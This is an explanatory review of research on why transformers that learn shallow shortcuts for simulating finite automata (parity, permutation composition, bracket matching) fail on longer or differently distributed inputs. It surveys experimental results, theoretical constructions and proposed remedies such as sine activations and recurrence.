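# Why transformers' shortcuts for simulating automata fail on longer inputs, and what has been tried to fix them

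## What is an automaton shortcut, and what is length generalization?

A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time and keeps track only of which of a limited number of states it is in. For example, a coin unlocks a turnstile and a push locks it again, so its response to the next coin or push depends only on whether it is locked now. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, instead process all the symbols at once in a fixed number of layers. A transformer can still learn to give the automaton's state after every symbol, and when it does so in far fewer sequential steps than there are symbols, its computation is an automaton shortcut. Length generalization is a trained network's ability to stay correct on strings longer than any in its training data. Transformers that have learned shortcuts are often close to perfect at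 the training lengths but poor beyond them.

The automata in this research are tiny, but many practical tasks also depend on tracking a changing state. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives following a conversation, navigating, reasoning about code and playing games as examples. With a toy automaton, an experimenter can compute the right answer for a string of any length, which is rarely possible with a conversation.

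### Semiautomata, parity and permutations

A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and symbol. (A full automaton also has a rule that turns states into outputs, such as "accept" or "reject".) From a starting state q₀ and an input σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_T, the semiautomaton produces the state sequence q₁, q₂, …, q_T by the rule

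qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

A network simulates the semiautomaton at length T if it outputs this whole sequence of states correctly for every possible input of T symbols, so a single wrong state on a single input is enough to fail. This definition comes from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the subject's terminology.

Parity is the simplest test. The states are 0 and 1, and so are the input symbols. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 flips it. If the state starts at 0, it is 1 exactly when the string so far contains an odd number of 1s.

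Permutation composition is harder. The input is a series of reorderings of some objects, and the state is the order that results. Li and colleagues write a reordering of five objects as five digits, which give the new place of each object in turn. For example, 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects, so it turns ABCDE into DBCAE. If 12534 comes next, it moves the third object to fifth place, the fourth to third and the fifth to fourth, which gives DBAEC. The single reordering 32514 has the same effect as the two together, and the task is to keep track of this combined reordering as each new one arrives.

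A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. The bracketing of a long product doesn't affect the result, one element changes nothing when combined with another, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 reorderings of five objects form the group S5. S5 is the hard case because, as David Barrington proved in 1986, tracking products in it is as hard as any problem in NC1, a broad class that includes simulating every finite automaton. Reorderings of four or fewer objects are easier because their groups break down into simple counters.

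### What a transformer does with a string

A transformer turns each symbol into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and usually adds a positional encoding, which represents the symbol's position in the input. (A transformer without positional encoding is called NoPE.) The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with its own weights.

Every layer has two parts. In the attention part, each position assigns weights to itself and the positions before it, and receives the weighted average of their vectors. The weights are never negative and add up to one. If nearly all the weight falls on one position, attention roughly copies that position's vector, and if the weights are equal, it averages all the vectors so far. The other part is a small feed-forward network, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies the same function to each position's vector separately and moves no information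 between positions.

A transformer's number of layers, or depth, is fixed when it is designed, so a string of ten symbols and a string of a thousand go through the same stack. A recurrent network instead keeps a hidden vector h and updates it at every symbol with the same function g, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, uₜ), where uₜ is the vector for the current symbol. If g can represent δ, the recurrent network can simulate the semiautomaton, and a longer string only requires more applications of g. Recurrent networks are slower because they need T sequential steps to process T symbols, whereas a transformer processes all positions in a layer in parallel. Looped transformers share features of both designs, since they apply the same block of layers repeatedly but process the positions in each layer in parallel.

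### The parity of 1011, three ways

The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is odd. An automaton that tracks parity starts in state 0 and reads one symbol at a time. The first 1 flips the state to 1, the 0 leaves it unchanged, the next 1 flips it back to 0, and the last 1 flips it to 1 again. This is the iterative solution, and it takes four updates for four symbols. A transformer could copy it by doing one update per layer, but it would need as many layers as the string has symbols.

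The tree method combines functions instead of states. Each 1 stands for "flip" and each 0 for "keep". For the string 1011, the first round combines "flip, keep" into a flip and "flip, flip" into a keep. The second round combines those two results into a flip, which takes the starting state 0 to 1. Two rounds are enough for four symbols because each round doubles the length of string that one function covers. To get the state at every position, not just the last, the method combines each position's function with that of the position one place back in the first round, two places back in the second, four in the third, and so on.

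An even shorter method is to count the ones, 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, and take the remainder after dividing by 2, which is 1. The order of the symbols does not matter.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State, symbol by symbol | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree, after round 1 | flip | flip | flip | keep |
| Tree, after round 2 | flip | flip | keep | flip |
| Number of ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
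| Remainder modulo 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Counting suits a transformer, though with a catch. Attention with equal weights computes an average, which for 1011 is 3/4. The string 10111011 also averages 3/4, and its parity is even. To recover the count, the network has to correct for position. Liu and colleagues do this in their one-layer construction with a padding symbol that soaks up part of the attention, so that every real symbol gets the same weight, 1/(2T), wherever it stands. The MLP then receives the count divided by 2T and has to output 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on as the count rises. An MLP made of ordinary units has no built-in notion of a remainder. In the construction it is effectively a lookup table, with four hidden units for every count that can occur, and its width therefore grows in proportion to T. (Units with a periodic response, such as a sine wave, would remove that need.)

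Counting swaps is not enough for permutations of three or more objects, because swapping A with B and then B with C gives a different arrangement from doing the same swaps in the opposite order. The tree still works because function composition is associative, so a₀a₁a₂a₃ equals (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃).

### Definition and existence

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks f₁, f₂, f₃, … in which f_T simulates the semiautomaton on inputs of length T and has depth o(T), meaning that depth divided by T goes to zero as T grows. An iterative solution with one layer per symbol is not a shortcut, because that ratio stays at 1. To be of interest, a shortcut must also have width at most polynomial in T, since a constant-depth network of enormous width could store the answer to every string.

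By definition, the shortcut f_T is correct on every string of length T, whereas elsewhere in machine learning "shortcut" usually means a spurious cue that happens to predict the label. The definition doesn't specify how the networks for different lengths relate to one another. The networks for lengths 40 and 400 may have different weights, and in the counting construction they have different widths. The existence of good shortcuts at every length therefore doesn't imply anything about how one network trained on one range of lengths will perform on another.

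The tree method always gives a shortcut of logarithmic depth. It can simulate any semiautomaton with ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers, or 7 layers for 100 symbols and 20 for a million, and the width depends only on the number of states. Many semiautomata, the solvable ones, also allow a constant depth that does not grow with T. By a 1965 theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, every finite semiautomaton factors into elementary parts, somewhat as a whole number factors into primes. In solvable semiautomata, the only parts are counters that wrap around, as parity does, and memory cells that hold the last value written to them. A single transformer layer can imitate either kind of part.

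S5 is not solvable, and neither is its subgroup A5, the 60 reorderings that an even number of swaps can produce. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and numerical precision of order log T bits can simulate either group at large T unless two complexity classes, TC0 and NC1, are equal. TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with gates that take majority votes. NC1 allows logarithmic depth, but each gate can have only a few inputs. Complexity theorists expect the classes to differ but have not proved it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), on when a transformer can do without written-out reasoning, takes this separation as its only unproved assumption.

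### Training at length 100

Existence proofs leave open whether training will find any of these solutions. Liu and colleagues tested this on 19 semiautomata. These were counters modulo 2 to 8, two products of parity counters, polygon symmetry groups of up to eight elements, the quaternion group, A4, S4, A5, S5, two "gridworlds" where a walker moves left and right between walls, and a checker of nested brackets. The researchers trained transformers modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on random strings of 100 symbols, and supplied the correct state at every position. Each network was trained on at most a few million of the more than 10³⁰ possible strings, which rules out memorization.

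With enough layers, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on each of the 19 automata when tested on new strings from the same source as the training data. The bracket checker and the smaller gridworld needed one layer, and parity reached 99.8% with two. Accuracy on S5 was 7.9% with one layer and 51.8% with eight, and it first exceeded 99% with thirteen.

The required depth did not simply follow the theory. With seven layers, transformers reached 100% on A5, which is not solvable, but they needed ten to pass 99% on A4, a solvable subgroup of A5. Liu and colleagues suspect that the larger group's states are more informative labels to learn from. They do not try to distinguish constant from logarithmic depth, which would be hard to do at a single length of 100.

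The reported accuracies are the best of 20 runs, and many runs did worse. On parity, the best runs scored 100%, but the median run scored 83.0% with two layers and 86.4% with twelve. Accuracy also sometimes fell during training. The results show that ordinary training can find accurate shallow solutions, but not that it does so reliably.

They also don't establish which solutions the networks found. Liu and colleagues examined some gridworld models and found attention heads that averaged over the whole past and others that picked out the walker's latest contact with a wall, much as in their own construction for that task. For permutations, Li and colleagues later found that language models learned either the tree method or a variant that first works out whether the number of swaps is even or odd. They found no sign of step-by-step updating.

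### Measuring length generalization

A test of length generalization needs a training range and at least one test range beyond it. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026), for example, five people each hold a coloured ball, pairs of them swap balls, and the network must name the colour each person holds at the end. Training examples have 2 to 10 swaps. The tests use new examples with 2 to 10 swaps to measure in-distribution accuracy, and examples with 11–19, 20–40 and 40–80 swaps to measure length generalization.

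The result depends heavily on what counts as correct. Jung and colleagues report slot accuracy, the share of people whose ball the network gets right, and exact match, the share of answers in which all five are right. Guessing gives 20% slot accuracy but less than 1% exact match, because there are 120 possible arrangements. On parity, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 50% means that the output carries no information about the answer. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an eight-layer transformer trained on strings of 3 to 40 bits averaged about 95% near the top of that range and 50% at 256 bits.

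When a network outputs a state after every symbol, researchers can score the last state, average accuracy over all positions, or require the whole sequence to be right. Zhang and colleagues used all three for S5, and the differences between them can mislead. Their transformer, trained on sequences of 32 swaps, got 0.85% of final states right at 512 swaps, which is no better than guessing, yet it averaged 9.3% over all positions. The first 32 positions lie within the training range and make up 6% of the 512, so they can account for most of that average without any length generalization. The 99% figures of Liu and colleagues are also averages over positions. If errors were independent across positions, 99% accuracy per position would leave only about 37% of 100-symbol strings entirely correct.

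*PAR* (2026) summarizes the curve with one number, the extrapolation factor. This is the first test length at which accuracy drops below the midpoint between chance and 100%, divided by the longest training length. If chance is 20%, the midpoint is 60%, so a network trained on up to 16 moves whose accuracy first falls below 60% at 64 moves has a factor of 4.

If a network is trained on strings of 40 bits, a random string of 80 bits has positions that never appeared in training and about twice as many ones. A change in the number of state-changing symbols is a count shift, and it can occur without a change in length, for instance when nine tenths of the 40 bits are ones instead of half. Liu and colleagues tested their transformers on both longer strings and count shifts.

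## How do trained shortcuts fail on longer or differently distributed inputs?

When a transformer gets the parity of a longer string wrong, the cause could be the extra positions, the extra 1s, or both. In experiments that keep the length fixed, changing only the number of 1s is enough to make transformers fail. The effect of length alone is harder to test, though a few results bear on it.

### Different numbers of ones at the same length

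Liu and colleagues trained transformers on random 40-bit strings in which zeros and ones were equally likely, then tested them on new 40-bit strings with the probability of a one set at values from 0.05 to 0.95. Accuracy fell sharply as the probability moved away from 0.5. In the same tests, an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what its hidden vector keeps, had perfect accuracy at every setting. The training strings therefore contained enough information to learn the rule.

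When both bits are equally likely in the training data, strings with very many or very few ones are rare. Only about one 40-bit string in 11 million has 36 or more ones, and Liu and colleagues trained each network on at most 5 million strings. When the probability of a one is 0.9, a 40-bit string has 36 ones on average.

Liu and colleagues also grouped the test results by the number of ones. Accuracy was lower for counts that were rarer in training, and lower for low counts than for high counts. The networks had to give the parity after every bit, so low counts came up many times in training, but almost entirely near the start of a string. The fourth 1 typically arrives around the eighth bit, and a string with four or fewer ones in its first 40 bits is as rare as a string with 36 or more. The networks may therefore have learned to link counts to positions. Accuracy on low counts improved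 significantly when the position numbers were shifted at random during training, which supports this explanation.

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, separated the number of ones from the length of the string more cleanly. They fine-tuned (further trained) LaMDA, a family of language models that Google had pretrained on ordinary text, to give the parity of a 30-bit string directly. The training strings had 10 to 20 ones, with each number equally common, and the test strings had 1 to 30. Every string had the same length, so no position was new. Accuracy was 100% on strings with 10 to 20 ones and about chance on the rest.

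That average hides a regular pattern in which accuracy outside the training range swung between 0% and nearly 100% from one count of ones to the next. The models tended to give one answer when ones clearly outnumbered zeros and the other when zeros clearly outnumbered ones, although which bit is more common carries no information about parity. Parity alternates as the count rises, so a fixed answer is right for every second count. The errors on these strings therefore came mostly from relying on the more common bit, rather than from scattered mistakes in an otherwise sound calculation.

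### Longer strings

For their length tests, Liu and colleagues kept zeros and ones equally likely, trained on sequences of 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 8 to 128. The transformers' accuracy on parity dropped sharply beyond 40, while the LSTM's stayed perfect. Unfamiliar positions explain part of the drop, since shifting or removing the position numbers helped, but neither change brought the transformers up to the LSTM's accuracy.

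The same thing happened on the Dyck task, which uses two kinds of bracket nested at most four deep. The state is the list of brackets still open. This had been one of the easiest tasks in the tests at length 100. It doesn't require computing the remainder of a growing count, so the failure is not confined to parity and similar tasks.

Anil and colleagues studied whether larger models do better on longer inputs. They fine-tuned four LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on random strings of up to about 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. The models were close to perfect at the training lengths and failed in the same way on longer strings, so size made little difference. Pretraining doesn't seem to have mattered much either, because in early experiments randomly initialized networks often gave similar results inside and outside the training range.

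Anil and colleagues repeated the test with short computer programs. Each line set or changed a true-or-false variable, and the model had to give the value of the variable in the last line. Three such variables have only eight combinations of values, so this task also involves tracking a small state. Models fine-tuned on programs of 3 to 8 lines were nearly perfect at those lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer programs of up to 19 lines. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the same programs with the lines shuffled, which made it impossible to work out the answer by following the program. On the longer programs, the models trained on unshuffled lines did no better than this one.

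Difficulty depended more on the length of the chain of variables that relied on one another than on the number of lines. In a more varied set of programs, many lines had no bearing on the answer, so a long program could still have a short chain. A model trained on programs of up to 16 lines coped well with longer ones when the chain was no longer than those in training. At a given chain length, it was about as accurate on programs with 20 operations as on shorter ones. This fits the 30-bit parity test, where the number of state changes mattered even though the number of symbols was fixed.

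Limiting the number of ones does not seem to be enough to make transformers generalize to longer strings on parity. If no string may contain more than, say, 50 ones, a longer string has more positions but no higher maximum count. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers still fail on longer strings with such a limit. They fail even though the limit makes the task expressible in C-RASP, a small programming language of counting and comparing, and expressibility in C-RASP usually predicts length generalization. This result does not isolate length as cleanly as the 30-bit test isolates the count, because short training strings may rarely contain the higher counts that the limit allows.

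Zetzsche and colleagues also tested whether transformers could tell if a string contains more than a given number of 1s. The transformers were nearly perfect on longer strings, so they can evidently use counts at new lengths for some tasks. As 1s are added to a string, the answer to this task changes only once, whereas the parity answer changes with every added 1.

### From 40 symbols to 500

The most extensive of the early experiments used much longer test strings. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy classifies formal languages by the kind of memory that a machine needs to process them, and its lowest level, the regular languages, covers what finite automata can do. Four of the tasks were at this level:

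- Even pairs: say whether the first and last symbols of a string match. (The name comes from an equivalent definition, which counts the places where neighbouring symbols differ.)
- Modular arithmetic: work out a sum such as 1 + 2 − 4 and give the result modulo 5.
- Parity.
- Cycle navigation: follow steps forwards and backwards around a circle of five places and give the final place.

All training strings had 1 to 40 symbols, and all test strings had 41 to 500. The researchers trained five-layer transformers with five choices of positional encoding (including none), three learning rates and ten random starting points, for a total of 150 runs per task. They trained each network for a million steps, which they found sufficient for near-optimal performance at the training lengths. They reported the best run in their main results because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn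 the right algorithm at all. The best of the 150 transformers scored 52.0% on parity, where guessing would score 50%. The best simple recurrent network (RNN) and the best LSTM scored 100% on all four tasks.

The hidden vectors of an RNN trained on parity fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the latest symbol. This is what one would expect if the RNN had learned a finite automaton, though a slightly larger one than necessary.

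*Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) nearly replicates these 2022 experiments and gives the same result for parity. It used the same training and test lengths, and its networks included transformers with two newer positional encodings: ALiBi, which reduces attention to distant symbols, and a randomized form of RoPE, which represents positions as rotations. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, first from the 2022 experiments and then from the 2026 ones, with the best transformer run in brackets.

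| Task | Chance | Transformer, 2022 | RNN, 2022 | LSTM, 2022 | ALiBi transformer, 2026 | RoPE transformer, 2026 | RNN, 2026 | LSTM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 50 | 67.7 (96.4) | 100 | 100 | 61.1 | 91.5 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Modular arithmetic | 20 | 23.1 (24.2) | 100 | 100 | 54.4 | 31.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 50 | 50.4 (52.0) | 95.5 | 100 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Cycle navigation | 20 | 33.9 (61.9) | 100 | 90.0 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 100 | 60.3 |

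Transformers do best on even pairs, where everything between the first and last symbols is irrelevant. Cycle navigation resembles parity, with a remainder modulo 5 instead of 2, yet the best transformer in 2022 scored well above chance on it. Delétang and colleagues found that on strings of 20 symbols, its internal vectors formed five clear clusters, one for each answer, but the clusters gradually merged as the strings grew longer. A score averaged over all lengths can therefore hide a slow decline.

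Recurrence evidently does not guarantee length generalization. In the newer experiments, the LSTM averaged only 60.3% on cycle navigation and the RNN 77.4% on even pairs. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design that can process a whole string in parallel during training, scored 53.4% on parity. Unlike the transformers, however, the RNN and LSTM can learn parity from short strings and stay correct on strings more than ten times as long.

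Pert and colleagues' networks have only around 160,000 parameters, so their results are evidence about architectures and not directly about today's large language models. Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer transformer failed on parity in the same way.

Longer training strings don't remove the problem. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tests transformers on 50 regular languages and raises the maximum training length from 50 to 200. On languages that C-RASP can express, the transformers stayed nearly perfect well past the training range. On the others, accuracy fell rapidly, usually soon after the training range ended. If the transformers had only needed more exposure to each task, quadrupling the maximum training length should have helped more.

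### Same training loss, different results

Networks that perform equally well at the training lengths can perform very differently on longer inputs. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same parity data with different learning rates (the size of each update to the weights) and batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update). The runs reached roughly the same in-distribution loss, the error measure that training minimizes, but their accuracy on strings outside the training range varied widely.

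In-distribution loss predicted almost nothing here about which network would generalize best, although in many other tasks it is a good predictor of how a network will do when the data change. Larger learning rates tended to improve length generalization. In their main experiments, Anil and colleagues used the largest rates at which training stayed stable, so a learning rate that was too low is unlikely to explain the failures there.

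Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Delétang and colleagues' transformers had a standard deviation of 15.2 points on even pairs across random starting points. The best run, at 96.4%, therefore looks like a solution to the task, even though the average was only 67.7%. On parity, the standard deviation was 0.7 points, and no run did much better than guessing.

### Where the studies agree and where they differ

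All the studies that tested parity found that transformers trained to answer directly did not generalize reliably beyond the training range. This held for networks with a few hundred thousand parameters and for one with 64 billion, for several positional encodings, and whether the networks were trained on every intermediate state or only on the final answer. In the studies that included an LSTM for comparison, it learned parity and still computed it correctly beyond the training range. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) found a similar but less consistent pattern across a wide range of languages, with RNNs and LSTMs often doing better than transformers at deciding whether a string belonged to the language.

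The studies differ more on how steep the decline is, and some of that difference may come from how they score accuracy. Delétang et al. and Pert et al. score only the final answer on these tasks, whereas Liu et al. average over all positions in their main experiments. On 128-bit strings, a parity network that was perfect up to the fortieth bit and at chance afterward would average about 66% over all positions but only 50% on the final answer.

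The two groups' results also differ on tasks other than parity. On modular arithmetic, Delétang and colleagues' best transformer scored 24.2%, whereas Pert and colleagues' transformers averaged 76.0% without positional encoding. Both groups used the same input lengths and tried omitting positional encoding, so the gap presumably comes from other details of the networks or their training.

Results on bracket strings are mixed. The transformers of Liu and colleagues failed on longer strings, but those of Pert and colleagues did well with a single kind of bracket. With nesting up to twelve deep, the transformer with randomized RoPE scored 98.7%, compared with 92.7% for the RNN and 82.1% for the LSTM. The tasks differed, since Liu and colleagues used two kinds of bracket and required the full list of open ones, while Pert and colleagues asked only for a classification of the whole string. The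 two studies also used different positional encodings. Failure on brackets therefore seems to depend more on the set-up than failure on parity does.

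## Which part of the shortcut breaks?

The rule for tracking parity has four transitions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Even a short training string can contain all four, and longer strings only repeat them. A network that instead counts the ones and takes the remainder after dividing by two relies on the count, which can have 101 values in strings of 100 bits and 201 in strings of 200.

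Liu and colleagues trace the failures to this difference. They suggest that a network without recurrence may "hallucinate" an intermediate variable other than the state, such as the count, and that its accuracy then depends on how well the training data cover that variable's values. When the network learns only part of the computation, a shortcut in their sense can become a shortcut in the more familiar sense of a spurious cue.

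### Which counts appear in training

If each of 100 bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the number of ones has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. About 99.8% of strings have between 35 and 65 ones. Of a million strings, about 1,800 would fall outside that range, and probably none would have fewer than 25 ones or more than 75. Training on every intermediate state also covers the lower counts, but counts above 65 are still rare.

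If the probability of a one rises to 0.9, the mean becomes 90 and the standard deviation 3, so nearly all strings have between 81 and 99 ones. If the bits stay fair and the length doubles instead, nearly all strings have between 79 and 121 ones. Both tests require remainders for counts that almost never occurred in training, although the first test leaves the length unchanged.

Longer training strings include higher counts of ones but cover a smaller share of the possible counts. With 400 fair bits, the number of ones has a standard deviation of 10, so nearly all strings have between 170 and 230 ones. That range covers 61 of the 401 possible counts (15%), compared with 31 of 101 (31%) at length 100.

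By the same reasoning, transformers should occasionally make errors even at the training length, on strings with unusual counts. Liu and colleagues make this point about the small fraction of errors left in their best networks.

### Turning an average into a count

The coverage calculation assumes that the MLP receives a count, but attention with equal weights supplies an average. A string with 51 ones in 100 bits and a string with 102 ones in 200 bits both average 0.51, but 51 is odd and 102 is even. An MLP that receives only the average must give the same answer for both strings, so it gets one wrong.

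Adding layers does not remove this difficulty. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) studies transformers with fixed weights, built from ordinary MLPs and attention to earlier positions. As such a transformer processes finer and finer samples of the same input curve, its outputs converge to those of a single continuous function of the curve. Such a function is poorly suited to computing parity, because one extra 1 in a long string barely changes the proportion of 1s but always flips the answer.

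Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, describe how a symbol marking the start of the string can supply the missing length. If attention spreads equally over n tokens, including the start symbol, the start symbol gets a share of 1/n and the k ones together get k/n. The two strings above now give different pairs of shares, (1/101, 51/101) and (1/201, 102/201). Later parts of the network then have to recover k, which amounts to dividing the second share by the first. The network has to learn this division from the lengths in its training data.

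Transformers can in principle compute parity at every length. Chiang and Cholak (2022) proved this in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* by setting a transformer's weights by hand. As the strings get longer, the probabilities it assigns to "odd" and "even" both approach one half, but layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can keep the probability of the correct answer high. The proof does not show that training would find such weights.

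Precision is also a problem for networks that do recover the count. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text of at most L characters. On a text containing only n spaces, the attention step gives the fraction n/(n + γ), where γ is the weight on an end marker relative to the weight on one space. Each added space raises this fraction by less than the one before, but it has to raise the count by exactly one.

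To fix this, their construction makes γ very large, of order L², so that the steps are nearly equal up to L. The output layer multiplies the fraction by γ and rounds the result. With γ = 20,000, a text of 100 spaces gives 99.5, which just rounds up to 100. A text of 150 spaces gives 148.9, which rounds to 149, and this error of one reverses the parity, though it would hardly matter for most uses of a count.

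The network needs larger weights as L grows. Layer normalization with learned scaling after the attention step reduces the required growth from order L to order L^(3/4). If attention adds up its inputs without dividing by the total weight, the steps stay equal and the network counts correctly at every length with the same weights. Shaffy and colleagues prove which weights would work but don't show which weights training finds. They do identify the division inside attention as a source of the difficulty.

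In Liu and colleagues' one-layer parity construction for T symbols, a padding symbol keeps the other attention weights constant. This symbol receives half the attention at position T and would receive none at position 2T. A network built this way for 100 symbols therefore cannot keep the weights constant beyond 200 symbols, even if its MLP gives the right remainder for every count.

### Turning a count into a remainder

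Many MLPs consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. As the count rises, the output of such an MLP follows a line with a finite number of bends. After the last bend the line is straight, so it can cross the boundary between "odd" and "even" at most once more, but parity requires a crossing every time the count increases by one. The smoother units in GPT-2 have the same problem because they also behave like straight lines for large inputs.

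In the construction of Liu and colleagues, each group of four ReLUs responds to one count and outputs zero for all others. For a count that no group covers, every group outputs zero, which stands for "even". The construction would therefore be right on half of these counts, much like the LaMDA models of Anil and colleagues.

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved a lower bound on the size of such a table. They studied the sum of m numbers modulo p, which is parity when p = 2. Their MLPs had one hidden layer and received exact counts of each symbol, so attention played no part. With ReLUs and no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), the hidden layer needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) units. For parity, that means at least 25 units for strings of 100 bits and 250 for strings of 1,000.

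They also proved that no MLP of this type can be right at two lengths that leave different remainders modulo p. Without bias terms, multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies all the output scores by the same number, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. The MLP's inputs for a string of 99 ones and a string of 100 ones differ only by such a multiplication, so it gives both the same answer, even though one has odd parity and the other even. Bias terms remove this obstacle, but the number of bends remains finite.

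A periodic unit makes the table unnecessary. For parity, cos(πk) is 1 for even k and −1 for odd k, however large k is. Huang and Li proved that two sine units with bias terms are enough for any modulus at every length. They then trained MLPs on seven lengths from 2 to 19 and tested them on lengths up to 811. With enough training data, the MLPs with sine units were nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths. Those with ReLUs struggled even at the training lengths and soon fell to chance on longer inputs.

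In a transformer, sine units would repair only the remainder step. If attention still supplied an average, the MLP would give the same answer for 51 ones in 100 bits and 102 ones in 200, because both average 0.51. Huang and Li put sine units into a one-layer transformer, which learned from less data, but they tested length generalization only in their MLP experiments, not in the transformer.

### Do unfamiliar counts cause the errors?

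Anil and colleagues' 30-bit test changed the counts but not the length. Chang and Bisk tried to isolate the effect of unfamiliar counts in longer strings. They trained transformers with up to four layers to number the symbols in rows of up to 50 *a*'s, then tested them on rows of 51 to 100.

A longer row normally also has new positions and new answers. To avoid this, Chang and Bisk began each row with a starting number, so a row of 50 could produce answers up to 100. They also shifted the position numbers at random during training, so the later positions were familiar. With four of the five positional encodings they tried, the best of five runs of a four-layer model still scored only between 46% and 84% on the longer rows. The fifth encoding reached 99%, but it failed when the test rows were four times as long as the training rows.

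Two variations support the view that the missing counts were to blame:

- Chang and Bisk added training rows of up to 100 *b*'s, while the rows of *a*'s still stopped at 50. The best four-layer runs then scored at least 95.6% on 51 to 100 *a*'s with every positional encoding.
- In another task, each string mixed ten kinds of symbol, and the network had to keep a separate count for each kind. The test strings were up to twice as long as those in training, but no kind occurred more than ten times in either. With four layers, four of the five encodings gave at least 98% accuracy on the longer strings.

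In the first variation, training on one letter carried over to the other, which suggests that the networks used the same internal quantity to count both. The second variation shows that networks can handle longer strings when the counts are ones they saw in training, but this doesn't always hold, since the fifth encoding scored only 52.5% on that variation.

Changing which counts appeared in training changed accuracy, which is causal evidence that the training data matters but doesn't establish that a transformer trained on parity represents a count internally. Liu and colleagues base their case for an internal count on the pattern of errors across different counts. None of these experiments tried the more direct test of altering the suspected count inside a network and checking whether the parity answer changed to match.

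### The limits of pairwise combination

In the tree method, the set of possible intermediate results stays the same however long the string is. For parity, each result is either "flip" or "keep", so there are only four pairs to combine. For S5, there are 120 possible reorderings and 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. Training can cover these pairs well even if all its strings are short. A network that had learned the tree should therefore handle an unusual number of ones at a familiar length. Liu and colleagues suggest that this construction could help in the search for more robust shortcuts.

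If each layer combines two stretches of the input, L layers cover at most 2^L symbols. Seven layers cover 128, so a string of 200 needs eight. With only seven, the answer at the final position would combine symbols 73 to 200 and leave out the first 72. For parity on random bits, that answer would be right half the time, when the missing part held an even number of ones. For S5, it would be right only when the missing reorderings cancelled out, which happens in about one in 120 random strings. Combining more than two stretches per layer would raise the limit but not remove it.

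Spare layers do not automatically extend the tree. The seventh layer in the construction looks back 64 positions, and an eighth would have to look back 128. No string of 100 has positions that far apart, so training at that length cannot teach an eighth layer the distance it would need.

Even looking back a familiar distance may fail on longer strings. Liu and colleagues represent positions as points around a circle, so looking back a fixed distance means rotating by a fixed angle. Their network for 128 symbols also has 128 padding symbols in front, and these 256 positions fill the circle, so position 129 lands on the same point as the first padding symbol. Attention that should pick out position 129 would divide its weight equally between the two, and the result would no longer represent either one. Other ways of representing positions need not fail at exactly this point, but a correct combining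 step can still receive the wrong inputs in this way.

A longer string also makes it harder for attention to concentrate on one position. Suppose the right position receives 99% of the weight among 100 positions, and the scores of all the others are tied. With the same scores, it would receive about 91% among 1,000 positions and just under half among 10,000.

### How far two learned mechanisms extend

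Li and colleagues trained language models to compose sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, and found two mechanisms in them. In the associative mechanism, which is essentially the tree method, each layer combines the results for neighbouring stretches of the sequence. In the parity-associative mechanism, early layers work out in parallel whether the number of swaps is even or odd, and the network then finds the rest of the answer by combining stretches in a similar way.

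Both mechanisms were accurate up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly. Li and colleagues recorded the input length at which accuracy first dropped below 98%, separately for the complete arrangement and for parity, meaning whether the number of swaps was even or odd. In associative models the two cutoffs were the same. In parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate on longer inputs than the complete arrangement did, so the part that supplies the remaining information about the arrangement failed first. They describe that part as brittle and suspect that it may depend on heuristics or memorization.

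Models that learned the associative mechanism generally extended to longer sequences than those that learned the parity-associative one. In a small experiment, the researchers trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and all 100. All five models handled 25 permutations. When training moved to 50, only the two associative models coped with the extra length; the other three had learned the parity-associative mechanism.

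The depth limit doesn't explain the abrupt failure near 100. Most of the main experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers, enough for 12 rounds of pairwise combination, which could cover 4,096 permutations. More likely, the layers had learned to combine stretches only over the distances that occurred in training.

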